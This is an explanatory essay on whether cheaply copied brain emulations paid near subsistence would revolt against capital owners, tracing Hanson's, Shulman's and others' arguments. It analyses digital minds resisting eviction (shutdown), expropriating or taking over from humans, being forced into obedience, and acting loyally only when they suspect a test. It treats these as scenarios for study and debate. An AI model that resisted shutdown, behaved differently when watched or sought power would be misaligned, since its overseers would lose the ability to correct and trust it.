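# Would emulated human minds revolt against the owners of capital?

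## Emulated minds, their wages and their owners

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being, but economists and philosophers have debated the prospect for three decades, mostly because emulations are software and would be easy to copy. A firm with an emulation of one good accountant could make a thousand copies within hours. If copies were cheap enough, they would do most of the world's work, their wages would fall to roughly what it costs to run them, and the owners of land, computers and company shares would become very rich.

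The economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University described this future in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and has argued since then that emulated workers would have little reason to revolt unless they were enslaved. Critics doubt this. They picture an enormous class of educated, poor and often indebted people who face deletion when their money runs out, and they think no group would be more likely to rebel.

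Emulations also appear in the literature as "ems", "uploads", "bots" or "robots". The wider term "digital mind" covers any mind that runs on a computer, whether or not it began as a copy of somebody's brain.

### Copying a brain

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the basic method for emulating a mind. Researchers scan a real brain in enough detail to show the location and type of every part of every neuron. They model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A sufficiently powerful computer then runs all the models together, connected as the scan shows. The method is appealing because an engineer can copy a brain without a theory of intelligence, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read.

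In practice, a scan alone is not enough to emulate a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) states that researchers must also record the living brain's activity, because the wiring does not show how strongly one neuron drives another, and that the finished model needs a real or virtual body to act through. Mapping the wiring destroys the brain, because technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice. Software and human proofreaders then trace the neurons from one slice to the next.

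The same report distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by whatever means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the inner causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It will imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event, or say that it did not. It would presumably also keep the writer's grudges, loyalties and fear of death, which is why research on human rebels is relevant to emulated ones. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that brains would remain too poorly understood for anyone to make more than a limited set of useful tweaks, so an owner could not simply edit the grudges away.

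By late 2026, work on brain emulation had got as far as the fruit fly. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest whole-brain wiring map to date, which covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company's account of its own demonstration, describes a simplified model of about 140,000 fly neurons that steers a virtual body towards food and makes it groom and eat. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and states such as hunger. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded to public excitement over such demonstrations by writing that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a wiring map counts the connections between neurons but omits the exact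 strength and delay of each one. For humans, Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and that no laboratory has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Raw computing power is less of an obstacle. According to Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre has shown that a supercomputer can run a network with as many neurons as the human cortex, though matching the number of neurons does not reproduce a particular person's brain. A companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), considers insect-scale emulations possible within the decade. Max Schons, who co-wrote the report, says in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects a human emulation in the next few decades,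 but not in the next few years.

Language models, which learn from text rather than by copying a person's brain, became the first widely used digital workers, and the emulation case remains hypothetical. Hanson had expected emulations to arrive first, while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability.

### Why cheap copies mean low wages

Suppose a job pays 50 a day when 1,000 workers do it, and running one emulation for a day costs 20. Anyone who adds a copy gains 30 a day, so people add copies. Employers have already given the most valuable tasks to the first workers, so the newcomers do less valuable ones and the wage falls, say by 10 for every 1,000 copies added. At 2,000 workers the job pays 40, at 3,000 it pays 30, and at 4,000 it pays 20. People then stop adding copies, because another one would earn less than it costs to run. The original 1,000 now earn 20 as well,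 since no employer will pay 50 for work that an identical mind offers for 20.

A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker running and productive. Wages can fall to this level even if employers are not cruel. Human wages can stay above subsistence for a long time because it takes some twenty years to raise and train another worker, and people do not have children just because wages are high. Copying an emulated mind removes that delay. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that the first machine might cost many billions of dollars to build, its first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

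If production needs a scarce input that investment cannot quickly expand, each additional worker adds less than the last because there is less of that input for each worker to use. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives this usual explanation in a discussion of AI and human wages. Land is the textbook example. A city can double its emulated workforce long before it can double its sites and power lines.

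Training adds little to an emulation's wage because its cost is spread over many copies. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. A law degree is expensive for one lawyer but nearly free for each of a million copies of that lawyer. The extra amount matters when only one person's brain suits the work, because that person's copy clan (all the emulations copied from one original) could hold out for more until rivals appeared. Hanson estimates that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, and about 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds exist, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

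In the example, a factor of four would allow a wage of up to 80, more than the job paid at the start. "Near subsistence" in Hanson's sense could therefore include both workers who save a little and workers who cannot save, and much of the later argument depends on which kind is common.

Emulations would also be poor in an unusual way. By Hanson's account in IEEE Spectrum, their pay would cover rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, occasional spare parts, a few watts of power and a network connection. No human could live on that, but an emulation could do so without hunger, sickness or pain, in very comfortable virtual surroundings, while working most of its waking hours.

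Governments could try to stop wages from falling. Hanson concedes that minimum wage laws could force wages up and that strong worldwide limits on copying could prevent the fall altogether. But he doubts that anyone could enforce such limits without very intrusive surveillance, because cheap labour on this scale would be so valuable that a black market would supply it. This is a judgement about politics more than economics, and readers with more faith in regulators may reject it. The question of revolt arises only if the copies are made.

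### Who grows rich

The same example shows where the gains go. The first worker's output is worth about 60 a day and the thousandth worker's about 50, so 1,000 workers produce about 55,000. The workers receive 50,000 in wages, and the owners of the land and other fixed inputs receive 5,000. With 4,000 workers, the value of each worker's output runs from 60 down to 20, and the total is about 160,000. Wages come to 80,000. The owners of the fixed inputs have done nothing, but they now receive the other 80,000, sixteen times what they had before.

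The workers do not keep even their half, because their wage of 20 all goes to cover their running cost of 20, which is paid to whoever supplies the hardware, power and space. The even split comes from the invented numbers, and Hanson expects wages to be a larger fraction of world income than they are today. The direction of the argument does not depend on the split, because when one input becomes abundant, the inputs that stay scarce become more valuable.

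Growth would multiply the effect, because factories could turn out workers as fast as machines. Hanson estimates that such an economy would double every few weeks. Owners of real estate, and of the businesses that build, maintain or supply the machines, would see their wealth grow about as fast. An investment that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. Biological humans are supposed to live on what they own once they lose their jobs. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses a simple growth model to show that their wages might rise at first, while machines still complement human work, and then fall once machines replace it. Hanson and Bryan Caplan, another economist, agree that humans would go on consuming well above subsistence, while machines that vastly outnumber them would earn only enough to subsist, as Caplan wrote on Econlib.

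In this dispute, "unequal ownership" means that emulations do most of the work but own little of the capital, while a far smaller population owns most of it. Copying alone can cause this, even if the law lets emulations own property. If an emulation with savings of 1,000 makes 999 copies of itself and shares the money equally, each of the 1,000 emulations has 1. Hanson expects the number of machine minds to grow faster than the economy, so that wealth per mind falls while total wealth soars.

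Owners and workers would not divide neatly into humans and emulations either. A human who enters this economy with no shares, land or pension has no wage to fall back on. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy clans, and expects clans to act as financial units, so a clan might control a great deal of money even if nearly all its members are poor.

### Free, indebted and enslaved workers

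Emulations with the same wage may have very different legal statuses. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article lists several that local politics might produce: illegal workers without papers, legal slaves of their makers or owners, free minds who rent their bodies and face "eviction" if they cannot pay, and free minds with debts who face "repossession". A worker's lack of papers is little guide to who controls them, which leaves the other three statuses to distinguish.

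A free worker owns itself, keeps its wage and may refuse a job. It must still pay for the hardware it runs on, and if it cannot, the hardware's owner evicts it by stopping the emulation. An indebted worker also owns itself, but owes much of its wage to whoever paid for its copying, hardware or training. An enslaved worker has an owner who controls its actions, income and treatment. Slavery can exist even where it is illegal. Hanson expects most emulations to fear theft of their files, because a thief could run the stolen copy as a slave.

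Free, indebted and enslaved workers can look almost identical in money terms. Suppose each copy costs 20 a day for hardware and 2 for training, so that the wage settles at 22. A free worker who paid for the training in advance spends 20 on hardware and gets 2 back on that outlay. An indebted worker spends 20 on hardware and pays 2 to the lender. The owner of an enslaved worker takes the 22, spends 20 on hardware and recovers 2 for training. Slavery itself adds no profit, which is why Hanson thinks that slave ownership, though possible, would pay poorly.

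Hanson also remarks that the forecasts of wages and growth hardly depend on which legal position is most common. That seems right for wages but not for revolt, because workers in different legal positions would be fighting for different things. Enslaved workers could win ownership of themselves and indebted workers could get rid of their debt, but free workers could gain only by taking someone else's property. A convincing argument that free workers would stay quiet may therefore not apply to enslaved ones.

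### What counts as a revolt

From here on, "revolt" means collective force or mass disobedience intended to cancel debts, end slavery or seize property.

Workers on strike withhold their labour to get better terms and expect to return to the same employer, who still owns the same assets. Emulated minds on subsistence wages could not strike for long without savings, because they would still have to pay for their hardware. For enslaved workers there is almost no difference between a strike and a revolt, because they have no right to stop work and a mass stoppage meant to end their slavery is already a revolt.

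An indebted worker can default alone, by stopping payment or copying itself to a machine the lender cannot find, and the lender writes off the loss. A million defaults in the same month may ruin the lenders as thoroughly as an uprising would, but they are a revolt only if the debtors act together to cancel the debts.

Expropriation, the taking of property without the owner's consent, can happen through legislation as well as revolt. If emulations could vote, they would outnumber everyone else and might tax or nationalise capital without violence. But they might not be given the vote. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly, and considers weighting votes by the speed at which each mind runs. With one vote per emulation, anyone who could afford to make enough copies could create a majority.

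## 1994: why uploads might keep the peace

Hanson wrote *If Uploads Come First* over the Christmas break of 1993, during his first year as a graduate student in economics, and the futurist magazine Extropy printed it in 1994. Most of it is about wages. Only a few paragraphs near the end deal with revolt, but they depend on the wage argument because it explains why the emulations are in debt. James Hughes, a bioethicist, later attacked the paper in a book. When he and Hanson debated it by email in 2006, Hanson explained that he had followed economists' usual practice of modeling a lightly regulated world first and adding regulations afterwards.

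### The lawyer who agrees to a copy

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is offered a paid-for copy of herself. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start with none of them. She does not mind whether there are more of her in the world, so she asks only whether the copy would find life worth living. If contract lawyers earn enough, she can say yes even when the copy has to borrow money to buy its brain and body and repay the loan from its wages.

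Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a worker costs 20 a day to run. Of that, 12 pays for power, space and repairs, and 8 goes to a lender, who gets back 800 over 100 days on a loan of 700 for the brain and body. Suppose also that the lawyer thinks life is worth living only with another 5 a day for small comforts, so she will agree to be copied as long as the wage is at least 25. As before, the job pays 50 when 1,000 lawyers do it and 10 less for every 1,000 added, so her copying stops at 3,500 lawyers. A rival who wants only 1 a day for comforts will keep agreeing until the wage is 21 and there are 3,900 lawyers. Someone content to live without comforts will keep agreeing until the wage is 20, which leaves her copies with nothing after they spend 12 on staying alive and pay 8 to the lender.

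Hanson argues that lawyers' wages would fall even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves on such terms. A few who accepted would be enough, provided they were too numerous to conspire to keep pay up. Lawyers who held out for more would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers grew, and a large fraction of the profession would be copies of those who accepted the lowest pay. Wages in other trades would also fall, though more slowly, because a copy could borrow money to learn a new trade.

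The lawyer's consent is weaker than it looks. A copy that starts work when the job pays 50 can expect to clear its debt in under three weeks. If thousands of others then bid the wage down to 20, its life will be very different from the one it agreed to. Hanson suggests in a footnote that the loan might be closer to a joint investment, with the risk shared. An investor who took a fraction of the copy's wage instead of a fixed 8 a day would also lose income when wages fell, and the copy would have less reason to default.

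Biological humans would also benefit from these repayments, because the investments they are supposed to live on would include shares in the firms that lend to emulations. Hanson argues that most humans would get richer if a large enough fraction of emulations' wages (40% in the example) went to paying off loans. A mass refusal to repay would therefore reduce the income that is supposed to replace human wages.

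### How lenders would protect themselves

An emulation that defaults may own nothing except the body it runs on, so a lender would have little to seize. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse credit to any emulation if another copy of the same person had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole clan of copies. He notes that the law would have to permit either arrangement.

Suppose one member of a 1,000-member clan defaults with 600 still owed. If the clan borrowed as a group, the other 999 each pay about 0.60 more, the lender loses nothing, and the clan has a strong reason to find the defaulter. If lenders had instead threatened to cut off the whole clan, the 999 pay nothing extra but can no longer borrow for their next bodies. This much harsher penalty gives each member a reason to prevent a default, but once one happens, they have all lost their credit whatever they do, so they have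 less reason to keep up their own payments. Lenders would also all have to keep to the boycott, even though any lender who broke it would find a supply of skilled workers with nowhere else to borrow.

Both schemes are designed to deal with individuals who default. If a whole clan decides to stop paying, no innocent members remain to put pressure on the guilty ones, and lenders can only threaten to withhold future loans. If the clan has also seized the factories that make brains and bodies, its members would not need loans to get either.

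### Who would be copied most

Hanson also expects that as wages fell, the population of emulations would grow mainly by copying capable people who will work for little and who "value life even when life is hard". Investors would speed this up by looking for candidates with the most extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay their loans. He says someone might try to produce such values with torture or the equivalent of drugs, rerunning the experiment from the same starting point each time. He does not recommend this, and suspects that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

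He also expects selection to favour clans that tolerate eviction. Suppose a clan can pay 700 for a copy that has a one in ten chance of earning 10,000 and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. A clan that takes this gamble 100 times spends 70,000, earns about 100,000 and has about 90 copies evicted. The profit buys about 40 more copies with the same attitude. A clan that regards each eviction as a death refuses the gamble and does not grow. Hanson compares how the survivors would regard eviction to how people now regard forgetting a party because they were too drunk, since they would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made.

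Hughes found this sinister, complaining that selection would weed out the emulations who might want unions or a minimum wage and leave only the diligent ones. Hanson replied that he was describing what competition would do, and that only drastic limits on copying could stop it.

It is less clear that such selection would make revolt rarer. Investors who choose good payers would presumably get people who honour their debts, which helps Hanson's case. But people willing to work for little are not necessarily obedient, and an emulation that thinks of eviction as like forgetting a party has less to fear from a failed uprising. Hanson observes that emulated soldiers with recent backups need not fear death, and the same would be true of rebels if they could keep their backups out of the owners' hands.

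### Student loans and short people

Hanson then considers whether emulations might refuse to repay their loans and seize other capital by force. He replies that our children could likewise refuse to repay their student loans or to pay for Social Security, the American state pension, and that short people could rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if their members coordinated, he says, but they rarely try.

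He gives two reasons. If short people killed the tall, they would have to worry that blond people might be next, with no obvious place for the killing to stop. Short people are also mixed in with everybody else, so "some of their best friends are tall people".

Fifteen years later, in the blog post *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson replied to readers who feared that robots would exterminate humans. He argued that everyone outside a small group, such as retirees, could always agree to rob or kill its members. But organising the attack is hard, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. Once people have organised one such attack, the next becomes easier, and everyone who took part has more reason to fear being a victim later. Attackers have more to lose when the victims have many ties to the rest of society. Such victims hear of the plan early and retaliate against the planners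 or propose another target, and their friends and trading partners suffer when they are gone.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a group will rebel just because it would win. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, the political scientists Fearon and Laitin make the compatible point that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence, partly because formal and informal institutions keep quarrels between individuals from spreading. The comparisons are weaker than the argument.

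### Where the comparisons break down

Short people are not a poor class with a shared debt to tall people, and killing the tall would not make most short people much richer. Height also varies by degrees, so it is hard to say who would be on which side, whereas indebted emulations would know exactly who they were and whom they owed.

The fear of being robbed next is a weaker deterrent when wealth is unequal. If ten groups own 10 each, and nine of them rob the tenth and share the proceeds, each robber ends up with about 11. Counting only money, a group should refuse to join if it sees more than a 10% chance of losing everything in a later round. If instead one group owns 91 and the other nine own 1 each, robbing the rich group also leaves each robber with about 11, but a robber now gains on average unless its chance of being robbed later is above 91%. People also value their lives, and fighting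 destroys wealth, so real rebels would be more cautious. Still, Hanson's argument is strongest where property is spread fairly evenly. He told Hughes that his scenario was consistent with both high and low concentration of capital, so the 1994 paper does not address the unequal case in particular.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace finds another gap. If an obvious line divides the victims from everyone else, and society has no other line as clear, people may treat robbing them as a special case and not fear being robbed next. The line between biological humans and emulations would be about as clear as any. Grace also doubts that peace with the elderly or the left-handed proves much about law, since most people would not want to rob them even if they could. That doubt is less damaging for emulations than for the alien minds she discusses, because a copied brain would start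 out with its original's sympathies.

Student debtors expect their degrees to raise their pay, and their generation will in time inherit its parents' houses and companies. If they seized that property early, they would risk a great deal for something their generation will get anyway. An emulation earning 20 a day has no inheritance coming, but it might hope to get ahead once it has paid for its body. If the body lasts 300 days and the loan only 100, the copy keeps 8 a day for the last 200 days and can buy its next body outright. But competing lenders could spread the loan over all 300 days, at perhaps 3 a day. New copies could then afford to work for 15 a day, and the older copy's surplus would shrink from 8 to 3.

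The pension comparison is stronger. In his later book on emulations, Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries of work and retire to very slow, very cheap hardware, where their survival depends on the stability of the society around them. Workers who hope to retire this way have a selfish reason to uphold a rule against the fast and strong robbing the slow and weak, which also protects biological humans. Workers who cannot save enough to retire do not have this reason.

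### Peace on condition of integration

Hanson says that violence is more common between groups that live apart. His examples are neighbouring nations that have gone to war, ethnic minorities that have revolted against governments run by others, and slaves and "other sharply segregated economic classes". A poor, indebted workforce of emulations that lived apart from its creditors would belong on that list.

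Because of these exceptions, Hanson advises that emulations should live and work among ordinary people, and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He thinks it would be unwise to banish them to space or the sea, tax them especially heavily, or treat them as property. The advice on tax is somewhat at odds with his proposal elsewhere in the paper that, if voters insist on protection, governments should tax emulations and copying and pay the proceeds to the losers. He admits in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich. He does not say how heavy a tax would be too heavy.

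Evidence on whether mixing prevents violence only partly supports him. In *Segregation and conflict*, Corvalan and Vargas (2015) found that ethnic and language segregation were associated with more conflict of every intensity, from protests to civil wars, but religious segregation was not. However, segregation was linked to conflicts escalating and continuing, not to their breaking out. If that carried over to emulations, integration might do more to keep a revolt small than to prevent one. A division between workers and owners may also behave differently from the ethnic, language and religious divisions in the study.

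Hanson's own description of emulated life makes close mixing with biological humans hard to imagine. He describes people about 7 millimetres tall with brains running some 260 times faster than ours, and billions of them living in a single high-rise under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. For one of them, a ten-minute chat with a biological human would last 43 hours, so few would have best friends who were biological humans. Shared banks, courts and shareholdings could survive such a difference in speed much better than friendships, so integration would have to be mainly financial and legal.

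Faster emulations would also make any peace shorter in human time. In his later book, Hanson still hoped that emulations would be reluctant to expropriate humans if the two shared legal and financial systems and kept many direct social ties. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%. That implies about 100 generations a year. At the 1994 paper's 260-fold speed, there would be about ten, and the chance would be roughly 5%. The 0.5% is made up, but the arithmetic shows how stable a society of fast minds would have to be. Hanson answered that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the emulation era, which he expected to last a year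 or two.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2024 about AIs in general, thinks Hanson is too quick to assume that laws and social pressure will still protect humans once AIs hold most of the hard power.

Integration would also need the consent of humans, who might refuse. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post, Hanson recalls asking his undergraduates what kind of robots they would like to have in future. Most wanted them weak, stupid and easily killed. When he asked how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Hanson took this as a sign that the transition would be stormy, though he had asked only one class. He thinks a law acceptable to both sides matters more than shared values, and he grants that very unhappy newcomers might revolt.

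## 2008: evicting workers who can no longer pay

In November 2008 Hanson set out his scenario again on the blog Overcoming Bias, during a long argument with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued mostly about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. The dispute about revolt began in the comments under one of Hanson's posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints it with the rest of the argument.

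Yudkowsky objected that emulations would be people, with "resentment of exploitation and other standard human feelings". They would be smarter, much faster and far more numerous than biological humans, and he did not find it historically realistic that they would sit still for more than a week while the humans traded them like assets. Hanson said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so one human week would be about 19 years for them.

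Hanson answered that he had not assumed slavery, and that he preferred free emulations who rent or borrow their bodies. He asked whether Yudkowsky really could not imagine great inequality without the poor immediately exterminating the rich, and what social science supported that view. Carl Shulman, a researcher who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied that most genocides of the previous hundred years had involved the murder and expropriation of an unusually prosperous minority. This is a fair warning to any small, rich group, but governments organised the best-known of these genocides, so the killings are better evidence of what a hostile state may do than of whether poor workers will revolt on their own.

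Shulman added that humans could lose their livelihoods without anyone attacking them. Modern governments often redistribute income, and an emulation can live on far less than a human. If trillions of emulations and a few billion humans shared the world's income equally, each human would get only a few times the cost of running an emulation, which would be too little to buy food.

### Alice and the Bobs

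Shulman developed the objection in a post on 23 November. He accepted Hanson's account of wages and asked what would happen when a landlord had to evict workers who could no longer pay.

In his example, one of Google's server farms holds millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, who specializes in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, newly trained emulations called Bobs do the work more cheaply, and the Alices know that Google will soon evict them.

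The Alices earn subsistence wages, so they have no savings to live on while they learn the new language. An investor would have to pay for the training. Suppose the language takes 100 days to learn and an emulation costs 20 a day to run. Retraining a million Alices would cost 2 billion. Training one Bob would cost 2,000, or 0.002 for each of a million copies. The investor will therefore train one emulation and copy it. If the investor chose an Alice, the clan would survive, but copies of the retrained Alice would replace the others.

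A small advantage is enough for one kind of worker to displace all the others from a server farm. If hardware rents for 20 a day, an Alice earns 20 and a Bob earns 21, the Bobs can offer 20.50 and no Alice can match it. A human firm with a 5% advantage might win some extra customers, but the Bobs can multiply until they fill every machine. Competition among them then pushes the rent towards 21, which returns them to subsistence until somebody trains their replacements. Shulman expects this to happen repeatedly. Most of the population would live at subsistence and have good reason to expect their income to fall below it soon.

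The example gives free workers a much stronger motive to revolt than they had in the 1994 paper, because Google will stop running even a debt-free Alice when she misses the rent. She would be revolting to save her life, and if she is about to die anyway, a failed revolt would leave her little worse off.

Shulman thought the Alices might find allies among the many other emulations that expected to be evicted. Hanson had argued in 1994 that people hesitate to rob a neighbour because they might be next, but in Shulman's example the same fear is a reason to join the revolt. The Alices would also have opponents, since the Bobs need the Alices' hardware and workers in other trades would like cheaper software.

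### From eviction to expropriation

Shulman summed up his case in four steps. The first two, which come from Hanson's own economics, are that investors copy the most productive emulations until these make up most of the population, and that competition keeps them near subsistence unless they own capital.

In the third step, Shulman argues that the capacity for political or violent action often depends more on numbers, abilities and access to weapons than on legal ownership. A human shareholder may own the server farm, but if emulations make up the army, the shareholder depends on them to defend it. Shulman concludes that capital holders are "likely to be expropriated" unless they can reliably secure the "self-sacrificing obedience" of emulations, by coercing them or controlling what they want.

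The earlier steps do not fully support that conclusion. Hanson had pointed out in 1994 that many groups could take property by force but do not. The Alices would have to agree on when to act, and each would be tempted to let the others take the risk. Shulman calls them "tightly knit", but copies of one person may not stay loyal to each other once their lives diverge. His conclusion also leaves out the possibility that owners could prevent a revolt by offering Alice something better than eviction.

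### The dilemma of control

Shulman argues that if owners could make whole lineages of emulations accept eviction without resisting, the same control would let one group use an obedient population of emulations to take over the world. He calls the result a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Owners need reliable control to keep the workers from taking their property, but they may then lose their independence to whichever group uses that control first.

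In earlier comments, Shulman had described how a leading country might do this. It would scan only able, expert and loyal people. It would test the copies exhaustively, some to destruction, and regularly restart the others from saved versions so that their values did not drift. Some copies would then run military robots and others would watch the human population, which would make the state safe from rebellion at home. Meanwhile, a huge emulated research staff would improve the technology until the state could extend its control to the rest of the planet.

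Hanson doubted anyone could get such loyalty from copied humans. He asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight, or ideologues split into factions. He also thought profit-seeking firms would choose sane people with high earning power to scan, and that such people were unlikely to be pathologically loyal. Shulman replied that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it to a private firm.

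The dilemma works only if evicting workers takes nearly as much control over them as using them to dominate the world. Google needs each Alice to stop once, with the law on its side, whereas a group bent on world domination needs its copies to obey new and dangerous orders for months, against rivals who may have the same tools. A landlord can therefore have enough control to evict workers but not enough to dominate the world with them. Shulman's argument is stronger where one group has the tools well before anyone else, because then no rival can use them against it.

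### Hanson's answer from poor societies

Hanson replied the next day in a post called "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He said the scenario needed neither pathologically obedient workers nor a totalitarian state. People with ordinary personalities in poor cultures, he said, had accepted genocide, mass slavery, the killing of unproductive slaves and old people, the starvation of the poor, and vast inequalities that raw ability did not obviously justify, and the vast majority of those cultures were not totalitarian. He thinks modern people find such things intolerable because they are rich enough to hold "luxurious attitudes".

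He also compared the shift to emulations with earlier changes in how people lived. Foragers found farming repugnant, and farmers could not see how industrial life would work. Yet the few groups that adopted each new way of life converted or displaced the rest. Mass eviction looks unworkable to people today, but he considered that weak evidence that it would be.

The examples show that societies can last a long time while treating many of their members terribly. They show less about whether the victims consented. A slave killed by his owner for being too old to work may not have accepted his fate, and the people who tolerated the killing were often not at risk themselves. Hanson gave no figures for how often such victims resisted. In Shulman's example almost everyone is at risk, so there is no large, secure majority to tolerate the harm.

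The first emulations would also start with the attitudes of the rich societies their originals came from. Hanson can reasonably expect those attitudes to change as emulations who dislike the new life decline to be copied, but the early evictions might come before they had changed much. His comparison of eviction to a forgotten party fits a copy made this morning better than it fits Alice, if she has spent years apart from any copy that will survive her.

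### Six ways to avoid a revolt

Hanson thought lenders would anticipate trouble. Where emulations were free, the owners of their bodies might have to promise each one a decent retirement before it would agree to a new loan. But he expected cultures that could avoid such promises and still have few revolts to gain a large competitive advantage, and he listed six ways to do this without slavery.

Three of them don't change Alice's motive but make it harder for her to act. Owners could fit bodies with a device, like a stolen-car tracker, that finds and disables any due for repossession. They could introduce better versions gradually, so that rebels have no obvious moment to rise together. They could also avoid using neighbouring hardware to house copies that will become obsolete at the same time.

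The tracker is the most direct measure, but rebels who seize it could use it against everyone else's bodies. Gradual replacement gives the remaining Alices more warning, and it is expensive. If each Bob earns 1 a day more than the Alice he replaces, spreading the change over 100 days costs the owners an average of 50 per Alice. Scattering the copies would make conversation awkward, though rebels could still plan by message. Hanson later calculated that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality.

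Owners could also weaken the motive by favouring clans whose members have trained in several different ways, so that a change of programming language ends only some Alices. This helps to the extent that Alice cares about her clan's survival as well as her own. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, later argued that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

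Owners could also arrange for other copies of the same mind to own the bodies and "pull the plug". Alice might trust another Alice to evict her only when it was unavoidable, and if she seized the server farm, she would be robbing her own clan. But this arrangement gives the clan capital, so it works by reducing the inequality that caused the problem. It would not protect a biological human who owns a server farm full of strangers.

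The remaining measure is to train only emulations that have never revolted, even in simulations. This affects who gets the job more than it affects Alice's reasons to revolt, because any worker who passes will still face eviction. It may also reduce her opportunity to revolt. Hanson's book predicts that emulations in unusual situations will suspect a simulation and behave especially loyally. Since a real chance to rebel would be unusual, a cautious Alice might pass it up in case it was a test.

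### What slow retirement would cost

Hanson mentioned in passing a kind of retirement that could remove the motive to revolt altogether: "perhaps immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". In his later work, an emulation costs roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. If a working Alice costs 20 a day, a retired Alice running at a thousandth of that speed costs 0.02 a day, so the hardware that ran one programmer can support a thousand retired ones.

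An owner could also pay for Alice's retirement in advance. If investments double every 30 days, as they might in an economy growing as fast as Hanson expects, they return about 2.3% a day. A deposit of 0.86 would then pay 0.02 a day for as long as the returns lasted. The table gives the cost of retirement at four speeds if Alice worked at 1,000 times human speed. The last column shows how much time she would experience in two calendar years, the longest Hanson expects the age of emulations to last.

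| Retirement speed, compared with work | Cost per day | Deposit needed | Time experienced in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20 | 856 | 2,000 years |
| One tenth | 2 | 86 | 200 years |
| One thousandth | 0.02 | 0.86 | 2 years |
| One millionth | 0.00002 | less than 0.001 | about 18 hours |

Keeping the promise costs almost nothing if retired workers run at a thousandth of working speed. In the earlier example, a copy borrowed 700 for its brain and body, so a lender could add the deposit and hardly change the loan. The growing number of retirees would not be a serious burden either. If a new workforce of the same size replaced the old one every week, it would take about 19 years for the retirees to cost as much to run as the workers.

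These figures weaken Hanson's claim that cultures which avoid retirement guarantees would have a substantial advantage. At this retirement speed, such cultures would save 0.86 per worker, much less than the 50 that gradual replacement costs in the same example. The advantage would be substantial only if emulations insisted on a much faster retirement.

However, each day that Alice experiences costs the same at any speed in this range, because it takes the same amount of computing. A thousand calendar days at a thousandth of her working speed cost as much as one day at full speed, and contain as much experience. Slowing down gives her the chance to be there later, when she might find work again or computing might cost less.

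Below a certain speed, slowing an emulation further saves very little money. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an emulation's speed halves its computing cost but leaves the cost of storing its brain unchanged, so at very low speeds storage is most of the total. Using Grace's figures for the brain's memory and computing capacity, Hanson put that speed somewhere between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. An emulation running at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

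### Would Alice accept it?

Suppose Alice values her working life at 100, retirement at a thousandth of her speed at 30, and being stopped at 0. If Google offers nothing, she gains from joining any revolt that has a chance of success. If Google offers retirement, and rebels who fail forfeit it, she should join only if she thinks the chance of success is above 30%. The numbers are invented, but a cheap promise of retirement could clearly give workers who otherwise had nothing to lose a reason not to revolt.

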